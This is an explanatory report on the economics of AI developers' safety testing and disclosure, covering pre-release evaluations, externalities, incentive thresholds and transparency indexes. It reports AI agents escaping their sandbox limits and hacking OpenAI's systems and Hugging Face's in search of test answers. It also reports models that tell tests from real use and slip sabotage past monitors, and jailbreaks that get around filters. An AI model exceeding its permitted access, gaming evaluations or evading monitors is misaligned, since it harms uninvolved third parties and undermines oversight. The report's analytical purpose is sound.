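# Shared and conflicting interests of AI developers and the public in safety testing and disclosure

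## What is tested, what is published and who bears the harm

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before such a company sells access to a new model, its staff test the model for dangers. They check, for instance, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. The company then publishes some of what it found. Outside organisations and governments test models too, but usually on terms the developer has agreed to.

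The developer that profits from releasing a model also holds most of the evidence on whether the release is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. How much that matters depends on how far their interests match the public's. They match in part, since a developer whose model leaks customers' files will lose customers. But many of the people a model could hurt are not the developer's customers.

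### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The release is a good example because an outside tester has published the dates of its work on the model, and because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September with a long account of OpenAI's testing.

Testing starts inside the company. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Researchers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Hard virology questions test what the model can do. A simulated office job can test how it behaves, for example whether it deletes files nobody told it to delete. To check the safeguards, testers try to trick the model into helping with something it should refuse ("jailbreaking"). "Red-teaming" is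 the broader term for having people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Some of these tests come before the company's own staff may use the model freely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model does what people want of it. This evaluation comes before internal use and is followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage OpenAI chooses the tests and its staff see the scores, but a mistake can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI tightened these controls after its own agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July 2026.

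Even a well-intentioned developer can get a false test result. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. One such evaluator for GPT-6.2 Astra was SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October to several variants of the same underlying model. One had the full safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Another ran without the biological classifiers, which are separate filters around the model that block dangerous exchanges. A third, which OpenAI never released, lacked both these filters and the model's own trained refusals on biology.

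With its filters off, the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was only about three points above GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The worrying result came from a test in which an agent tries to get genetic sequences past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request with their filters off, but this one refused 2.1%.

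SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale four days later. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have blocked an ordinary user anyway. SecureBio still cared whether the model itself refused, because a jailbreak can get around filters and OpenAI can switch them off for customers it trusts. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes before the release decision, and in this case it produced a fix before release.

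SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI decided which variants to provide. OpenAI saw the results before SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the release. If SecureBio had missed the fault and someone had later exploited it, the people who caught the disease would have been harmed most, while SecureBio would have lost some reputation and OpenAI rather more.

The large developers tie the decision to release a model to a safety framework, a written policy on which test results trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The company must have stronger protections in place above each threshold.

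Developers also interpret their own test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI said it was the first model rated High for speeding up AI research that it had released outside the company, and that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic likewise judged that its model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and that the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model was low.

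These verdicts are open to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then decides by intuition, without saying what number would have crossed its threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he objected to the one on how much Claude Mythos 5.2 speeds up AI research, because the evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating such work inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had based its verdict on Opus 5.5 partly on seeing no sustained doubling. METR's range includes values above and below that mark, but its estimate was for a somewhat stronger internal model, so it doesn't settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

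If OpenAI released GPT-6.2 too early, much of the cost falls on people who had no say in the decision. Two weeks before the launch, the company let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model. Then it began selling models with comparable abilities to anyone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that banks must prepare for attackers as well equipped as their own defenders. A bank has to spend money on that whether or not it is an OpenAI customer.

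When developers release a model, they write and publish a system card that reports their tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day of the model's release, and covers training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anyone can read the card, but by the time it is published the model is on sale.

System cards contain more unfavourable results than a sceptic might expect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary released with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model had become harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and under adversarial testing it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a comparison on computer tasks without the usual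 safeguards. But details of how a developer reached its results can be scant, as NPR found.

Cards also change after launch. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's passage on limitations, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. A clinic that chose the model because of the original scores would have borne any harm from the error.

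The last step is the incident report, a notice to a regulator, an affected party or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Laws in some places now require these reports for serious cases. Elsewhere the developer, who is often the first to know of an incident, decides whether to disclose it, and outsiders learn what they can from other sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the September launch, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is a machine-written digest of press coverage and records only potential harm from the model. A monitor like this can include only what the press has reported. Someone has usually been harmed before an incident report is made, so the report mainly helps protect others. Bengio and colleagues add that the lack of incident reporting makes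 it hard to tell whether any of the earlier steps reduce risk.

### Externalities

Economists define an externality as a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a homeowner near a factory smokestack, who lives with dirty air that neither the factory nor its customers pay for. Because the price of the goods leaves out this cost, the factory produces more goods and more smoke than it would if it had to pay the full cost.

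Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images of a real person made with AI without that person's consent. The user gets a picture and the developer may get a subscription fee, while the person in the picture, who had no part in the transaction, suffers distress and social damage.

A developer causes the externalities of its model, but by definition other people bear them. If a court orders a factory to compensate a homeowner it has harmed, or if disgusted customers go elsewhere, the factory now bears that part of the cost, which is no longer an externality. Economists say that the factory has internalised it. This matters for testing because a developer that considers only its own finances has much less reason to look for faults whose costs would fall on others than for faults that would cost it money.

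Externalities can also be good. Helbling gives the example of research, which adds to knowledge that others use without paying, so companies do less of it than would be best for society. A published safety test seems much the same. Rival developers, hospitals and regulators can all learn from it for free, while the company that ran the test pays for the work and bears any embarrassment.

The people at risk from a frontier model are unlikely to be able to protect themselves by bargaining with its developer. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and their neighbours can sometimes reach a deal without government direction. According to Helbling, this requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs and parties who are equally well informed. Frontier models fall far short of at least two of these conditions. Their potential victims number in the millions, and most don't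 know they are at risk. These people also can't check the developer's precautions, and Helbling notes that bargaining is unlikely to work when nobody can verify what the polluter promises to do. This is one reason disclosure matters even to people who will never read a system card.

### Owners, customers, third parties and the state

Four groups have a stake in what a developer tests and publishes, and they want different things. One group is the developer's shareholders, including employees who hold stock. They collect the profit from an early release and pay for testing, delay and any damages a court awards.

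Customers notice when a model gives wrong answers or wrecks a database, and they can stop paying for it, so a developer has good reason to find such faults first. But customers only press developers about their own losses. If a man asks for fake nude pictures of his neighbour and gets them, the neighbour is harmed, but he has no reason to stop paying.

Third parties, such as the neighbour or a saver whose bank an intruder has emptied with a model's help, never used the product. They have no subscription to cancel, and often they do not learn that they had anything at stake until the harm is done.

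Governments write the rules, often pay for the clean-up when something goes wrong, and help test models. Google, for example, worked with the US government on screening and pre-release tests of its Gemini 4 Carbon model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But a government's interests can differ from those of the people AI might harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may be reluctant to slow their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same.

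The groups overlap. A bank that uses GPT-6.2 to find security flaws in its own software is a customer, but it is also a third party if a thief uses GPT-6.2 to find those flaws first. When people contrast "the public" with developers, they mainly mean the third parties and, through the state, everyone.

### Wanting to know, and wanting others to know

Whether a developer's interests match the public's depends both on whether the developer wants to know what a test would show and on whether it wants others to know.

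OpenAI was plainly willing to test for the fault that SecureBio found, since it let the testers in and repaired the model before launch. Its willingness to disclose the fault was hardly tested, because the fault had been fixed by the time the story came out. With other results, a developer may test eagerly so that it can repair what it can, yet still prefer that rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers never see the scores. It may also prefer not to run a test at all, since a bad score can oblige it under a safety framework to add safeguards or delay release. That choice is hard to detect from outside because it leaves no test results to disclose or withhold.

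Developers cooperate with the public when they let outsiders test their models or publish results they could have kept private. Much of this cooperation rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires developers to make and no regulator enforces as such. Bengio and colleagues recount that sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that NPR reports includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

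The other relationship is among the developers themselves, who may share safety findings, for instance through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, or agree not to rush their releases. The public often gains from this cooperation, but not always, since developers could also agree to publish less.

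## When a safety test pays for the developer

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run one more safety evaluation before it releases a model. The test costs c, mostly in staff time and computing power, and has a probability p of finding a flaw that would cost F to repair. If the flaw stays in the model, it does total harm H. The developer bears a fraction s of that harm through lost sales, a worse reputation, damages or fines, and other people bear the rest.

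### Two thresholds

If the developer already knows about a flaw, leaving it in place costs the company sH and repairing it costs F. A developer that looks only at its own finances will therefore repair the flaw if

sH > F.

A test pays only if it can lead to a repair that the developer would want to make. Each such repair saves the developer sH − F, and the test leads to one with probability p, so the developer tests if

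p(sH − F) > c.

Society bears the whole of H, however the parties divide it, so from society's point of view the test is worth running if

p(H − F) > c.

The last two conditions differ only in s, the share of the harm that the developer pays for. A developer that paid for all the harm would make the choice that society wants. The smaller its share, the more it will skip tests that are worthwhile for society.

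A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. A test costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw. Repairing the flaw costs $20 million, and leaving it unrepaired causes $500 million of harm. Without the test, the average harm to society is $50 million. With it, society pays $2 million for the test and an average of $2 million for repairs, or $4 million in total. The test therefore saves society $46 million on average.

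If a repair costs 20 and the flaw would cause 500 in harm, the developer will repair a flaw it knows about only if its share of the harm is more than 20/500, or 4%. Testing requires a larger share because the developer must also pay to find the flaw. It runs ten tests, on average, for each flaw it finds, so each flaw costs 20 to find and 20 to repair, which raises the threshold to 40/500, or 8%. In general, the developer tests if s is greater than (F + c/p)/H, where s is its share of the harm, F is the cost of a repair, c is the cost of a test, p is the probability that a test finds a flaw, and H is the harm the flaw would cause.

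Now suppose the test also delays the release, which costs the developer 8, perhaps because customers sign up with a faster rival. Testing now costs 10 instead of 2, so each finding costs an average of 100 in testing, and the threshold rises to 120/500, or 24%. The delay raises the threshold this much because the developer pays for it with every test, including the nine in ten that find nothing. If the test ran alongside other launch work and only a repair delayed the release, the threshold would be 9.6%.

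| Share of harm borne (s) | Developer's loss from an unrepaired flaw | Average saving from a test | Repairs a known flaw? | Tests if testing costs 2? | Tests if testing costs 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 6% | 30 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 10% | 50 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30% | 150 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right remedy depends on the developer's share of the harm. Below 4%, a law that only requires testing achieves little, because the developer will find the flaw and release the model without repairing it. A law that only requires developers to repair the flaws they find can discourage testing. At a share of 2%, the developer would have to spend 20 on a repair that saves it 10, so it would turn down even a free test. The law would have to require both the test and the repair, or raise the developer's share, for example by making it liable for more of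 the harm.

A developer whose share is between 4% and 8% would repair the flaw if it knew about it, but won't pay to look for it. Either a duty to test or a subsidy is enough here. At a share of 6%, for example, the developer gains 1 from a test that costs 2, so anyone who covers slightly more than half the cost can get the test done. An outside evaluator that tests for free has the same effect.

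A developer whose share is above 8% tests and repairs out of self-interest, so a legal duty to do so mostly adds paperwork. But if testing delays the release, developers with shares between 8% and 24% will skip the test. The cheapest remedy is to shorten the delay, such as by giving testers earlier access. A waiting period for every developer could also help, since none would then lose customers to a rival that skipped the test.

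### Which harms the developer pays for

A developer's share of the harm is likely to be highest for unreliable output and leaks of customer data, since the customers who suffer can cancel their contracts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which damaged the company's reputation soon after its launch by threatening users as an alter ego called Sydney. Some work on such faults also makes the product easier to sell. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback makes it more helpful as well as less likely to insult people.

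The developer's share is much lower for misuse against strangers. Someone who loses money to a fraudster often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, let alone whose model it was. The share is also low for loss-of-control events, in which an AI system does serious damage that nobody directed, if the victims have no dealings with the developer. It is probably somewhat higher when the victim is a company, because a company with security staff and lawyers has a better chance of tracing such an event than a private person has of tracing a scam.

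Testing for diffuse and delayed harms probably pays developers the least. Bengio and colleagues count effects on the labour market and on human autonomy among the risks of general-purpose AI. A translator whose income shrinks over five years, as thousands of firms adopt a dozen different models, has no particular developer to seek compensation from. Even for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, which have many well-documented cases, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Without an estimate of the total harm, it is hard to charge anyone for a share of it. Bengio and colleagues also note that setting a limit on acceptable risk is especially hard when the effects spread across society.

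A developer's reputational incentive is also weaker when the harm is further off. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to get less credit for research on power-seeking (the tendency of an AI system to gather resources and influence) than for work on present-day risks, because most of the danger from power-seeking lies in the future.

Delaney and colleagues' count of company research fits this ranking fairly well. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and ten about making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Only three were about power-seeking, and none was about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. The 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, are an exception because few customers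 would notice this work. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. The count also leaves out unpublished work, which could be substantial because publishing defences might help attackers.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the experts saw users, other affected people and nearly every sector they assessed as vulnerable, but for most risks they placed the main responsibility on developers and on governance bodies such as regulators. The study describes the incentives as moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because someone else bears the harm, and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. This conclusion rests on expert judgment and economic reasoning, and the study did not measure what share of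 any harm developers bear.

A test can be profitable even if the developer bears only a small share of the harm, because the size of the harm matters too. If the flaw in the example could do $50 billion of harm instead of $500 million, the share needed to make testing profitable would fall from 8% to 0.08%. This may be one reason developers test whether their models could help make biological weapons, although most of the victims would be strangers. But disasters on this scale should also be rarer. If only one test in a thousand found such a flaw, the threshold would rise to about 4%. And a company cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond some point its share shrinks as the harm grows.

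### Tests that are easy to pass

A developer may also run a test to get a good result it can show people. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can use safety evaluations to support a claim that their systems are safe, and that governments increasingly require them. A failed test can hurt a company's reputation. Companies therefore have a reason to make their evaluations less rigorous than they should be.

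Suppose a clean result is worth 10 to the developer in the earlier example. Finding a flaw then costs it 30, made up of 20 for the repair and 10 for the loss of the clean result. It will prefer a thorough test to an equally expensive lax one only if its share of the harm is above 6%. At 5%, a thorough test that finds a flaw one time in ten is worth 7.5 to the developer after costs, while a lax test that finds a flaw one time in a hundred is worth almost 8. The developer will choose the lax test and miss at least 90% of the flaws the thorough one would have caught, but it can still tell customers that it tested the model.

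Delaney and colleagues think companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves partly so that they can shape them. This can be harmless, since insiders know technical details that outsiders do not. Paying an outside organisation to write the tests is only a partial solution, because it may go easy on a company whose next contract it wants. Financial auditors have sometimes been too lenient with their clients for the same reason.

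A developer can make a safety test easier without falsifying anything. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. A developer that pays for fewer rounds will probably hear about fewer problems.

Some evidence also contradicts the simplest version of this argument, that developers just set easy questions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly.

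Tests of dangerous abilities may be a special case, because a high score raises safety concerns but also helps sell the model. A bank, for example, wants the model that is best at finding security flaws in its software. Delaney and colleagues add that testing a model can teach a company how to make its models more capable. So the developer has reasons to test these abilities rigorously, but it has more room to be lenient when it decides what score would be too dangerous for release, which was Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic. The incentive to stop looking early is stronger in tests of whether safeguards hold, because showing that a model is easy to jailbreak doesn't help sell it.

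### Whether reputation closes the gap

Developers can reply that they bear more of the harm than it seems. Delaney and colleagues expect a company with a good reputation for safety to attract better staff and more customers, and cite surveys in which most respondents were concerned about AI risks. A bank buying a model for thousands of employees can ask to see test results before it signs. Researchers with rare skills can easily find work elsewhere if they think their employer is reckless. Reducing large-scale AI risks was also an important motive for all three companies in the study when they began. However, Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow.

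In the example, reputation would have to add only a little more than $25 million in expected losses to lift the developer's share from 3% to just over 8%, and a large company could lose that much in one cancelled contract. The appeal to reputation is a good reply when a flaw would cause a public scandal. It is much weaker for harms that nobody traces to the developer, and the developer's share of those was already the lowest. Customers also have less reason to leave if every rival has the same problem, and buyers who can't tell a lax test from a thorough one will trust both equally.

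The stock market can strengthen the effect of reputation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) argued that OpenAI's handling of the incident was likely to directly affect the price of its planned share offering. Employees who hold stock would also be affected.

### The Hugging Face attack

So far the calculation has included only harm from flaws that a developer failed to find or repair, but testing itself can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations that the company ran on several models with reduced safeguards. Most of the trouble came from a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents, copies of the models that carry out long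 tasks on their own, were supposed to work without internet access, and those involved in the attack were also supposed to work separately. Those agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's, largely to look for answers to the test. The attack did not improve their scores.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them went on to take part in the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked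 Hugging Face* (2026), so the counts cover little of the earlier episodes during training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The attack also involved interactions between AI systems, a field in which Delaney and colleagues had found no safety papers from the three companies two years before.

Hugging Face had to clean up after a test it knew nothing about. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock, with help from outside forensic specialists, to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small task for each of many people. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. Filters on other companies' commercial models added to the work by blocking Hugging Face's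 requests to analyse the attack, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a model that it could run on its own machines instead.

Forlini reported that by late July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so those customers had little reason of their own to demand better precautions.

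OpenAI still spent 3 million hours of processor time on the investigation, which experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Some of that may have come out of its existing research budget. It also paused some of its training, moved staff to security work and accepted delays to its research. In November, California sued the company over the attack (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The lawsuit may add to OpenAI's expenses.

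Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, he told CNN that his company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long court cases against the largest AI developers. Asked whether OpenAI had responded, he said only that talks were going well. He proposed the $100 million as a kind of common defence fund, so it is not a reliable estimate of Hugging Face's losses from the attack, which the company's disclosure did not quantify.

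The precautions OpenAI left out show that bearing only a small share of the harm can affect how a company tests. OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It later estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it had the benefit of hindsight. In another experiment after the attack, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

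OpenAI had a legitimate reason to reduce some safeguards, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities and refusals would have hidden them. Monitoring need not have interfered with that measurement. Delangue told Forlini he was not sure why any frontier developer would fail to watch its agents' logs constantly. TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, which would also suggest that better precautions were feasible.

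If a test can itself hurt outsiders, the earlier condition needs another term, e, for that expected harm, and society should want the test only if p(H − F) > c + e. The developer counts only the part of e that it will have to pay for. In the example, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents expected harm of 10 is worthwhile for society, but the developer will take it only if it would bear more than 10% of that harm. A developer that bears a small share of the harm may therefore test too little and, when it does test, take too few precautions. A law that requires more testing without requiring safe conditions could make careless testing a bigger problem.

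Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, but missed them or failed to act on them. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. When a related fault led to a security response on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and the evaluations resumed after some repairs. The formula for repairing a flaw treats the developer as a single decision-maker that acts on whatever it knows, but in a large company the people who find a flaw may have no power to stop the work. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can halt a run.

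How much of the harm OpenAI would pay for also depended on whether anyone traced the attack to OpenAI. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI discovered the connection four days later through its own investigation. Without that discovery, Hugging Face might have kept attributing the attack to an unknown criminal, and would have had nobody to ask for $100 million.

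## Why developers publish some results and withhold others

Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, it had to decide whether to tell anyone. Developers make the same decision about every test result and incident that outsiders don't yet know about. Economists have a well-known argument that withholding bad results doesn't work, because people notice the silence and draw their own conclusions. The argument depends on several conditions that don't hold in frontier AI, which explains much of what developers do and don't publish.

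### When silence gives a seller away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. They considered a seller that knows how good its product is and can prove it. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, and buyers know it has the evidence.

Suppose a safety test gives a model a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and all five scores are equally likely. Every developer has run the test, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If nobody published anything, customers would assume the average score, which is 60. This would underrate models that scored 80 or 100, so their developers publish. Customers can then infer that any unpublished score is 60 or less, and they lower their estimate to 40, the average of 20, 40 and 60. Now a developer that scored 60 does better by publishing. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so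 a developer that scored 40 publishes too. Developers that scored 20 gain nothing by publishing, but customers can infer their score from their silence.

Customers may assume that a developer withholding a test result has a bad one, which gives every developer except the one with the worst result a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for frontier models, competition for customers would leave little need for disclosure laws. But it requires every developer to have a result and customers to know that the result exists. Publishing must also cost nothing, and customers must understand the published scores, recognize a missing score as a bad sign, and be able to switch to another developer.

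### Models that nobody may have tested

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out what happens when a seller may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose five out of ten developers have not run the safety test and cannot prove that they haven't. The other five have run it, and each got a different one of the five possible scores. Customers expect an untested model to be average, so they would value a model they knew was untested at 60.

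If the developers that scored 20 and 40 keep quiet, seven developers are silent, and the average value of their models is

(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7 ≈ 51.

Customers treat a model with no published score as if it had scored 51. A developer that scored 60 therefore still gains by publishing, but the two that scored 20 and 40 would lose by it, so the unravelling stops there. Untested developers are worse off as a result, because customers mark their models down by about nine points in case they might be hiding a low score.

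In this example, a developer that hasn't tested its model has a reason to run the test in private. It can publish a score of 60 or more and hide anything lower, so customers will value its model at about 69 on average, compared with 51 if it doesn't test. A duty to publish every result would remove that reason to test.

Hiding a low score becomes harder as testing becomes more common. Once fewer than one in six developers has not run the test, customers value a model with no published score at less than 40, and the developers that scored 40 publish. Hiding would become pointless if every developer had to state whether it had run the test, even if it could keep the score private. Customers would then know which developers were withholding a score, and the original argument would apply to those developers.

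In December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released v3.2, which the company said came close to the best American models. The system card did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders could not know whether it had.

A customer who assumed the worst might have been unfair to DeepSeek, since v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, according to Transformer. But v3.2 has open weights, so anyone can download the trained model, run it privately and easily remove its safeguards. If a later test finds a serious fault in such a model, the developer cannot recall the copies. For example, after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually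 withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

### What publishing costs

Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops if publishing harms those who do it. Suppose every developer has tested, but publishing a score sets a developer back by the equivalent of 25 points, perhaps because rivals learn something useful from the report. Customers again start by valuing models without published scores at 60. A developer that scored 100 publishes, since it is left with 75. The other scores average 50, so a developer that scored 80 also publishes and is left with 55. The remaining three scores average 40. A developer that scored 60 would be left with only 35 if it published, so it withholds its score.

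The developers that publish no score now include some with models of average safety. A customer who assumed that all of these developers had scored 20 would be wrong about two out of three.

Publishing can help attackers as well as rivals, and the help to attackers matters more to the public. When rivals copy a safety method, the developer may lose some of its lead but everyone else gains, whereas almost everyone loses when an attacker copies a jailbreak. A developer can say that publication would have been harmful in either case, but the public should be grateful only when it withholds a working jailbreak.

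### Readers who miss things, and readers who buy nothing

Unravelling also depends on customers being suspicious of silence. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of customers assume that a model without published results is average and value it at 60. The others reason correctly that only developers with scores of 20 and 40 are silent, and value their models at 30. Customers then value a silent developer's model at 45 on average, so developers with scores of 40 do better by staying silent, as do those with scores of 20.

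Experts also have trouble finding what developers disclose, because developers scatter it over many documents. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked what companies disclose on 100 points. For six companies, the researchers and an AI agent each searched the public documents. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 points per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. Since specialists who spend weeks searching miss this much, an ordinary customer is unlikely to notice that a particular test is missing.

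A published score can also be hard to interpret. If a model saw the test questions during training, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Companies often described their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the work.

Customers give developers a commercial reason to publish test results; other people don't, however well they understand the results. Suppose a test measures how reliably an image generator refuses to make fake nude pictures of real people. The people in the pictures care about the score, but they aren't the ones buying the product. If customers pay the same whatever the score is, a developer with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing it, and even a tiny drawback is enough to deter it. The market is therefore least likely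 to force developers to publish results on the harms for which they bear the smallest share of the losses. Investors, employees and governments can put pressure on a developer that withholds results, but only if they notice that the results are missing.

### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured since 2023 how open AI companies are about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products are built on. A company gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its flagship model. In the December 2025 edition, 34 points cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems after release.

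Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, half as many as in 2024. The researchers used public documents to compile reports on six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two members of the team separately scored every answer and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then reply with corrections, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average final score on the index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in its history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures only disclosure, and a company can earn points by reporting bad results, so IBM's score is not evidence that its models are safe.

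Companies were most secretive about how they built their models. They earned 27% of the points in that category on average, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. This fits Verrecchia's account, since a rival would find this information useful.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a detailed score sheet, gives OpenAI one point on the first 29 questions, for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI got no point for saying that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering", because it did not list the steps. It also disclosed no figure for the energy used in training. The model answer for that question calculates energy from the amount of computation, so a rival could use an energy figure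 to work out how much computation the training took.

Protecting secrets from rivals doesn't explain every omission, however. A company could earn the point on payments for licensed data just by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose them, but OpenAI provided no information on that question either.

Some of the results look more like unravelling. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which are better placed than most customers to ask for documents and buy elsewhere if they don't get them. But this is a small group, and one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

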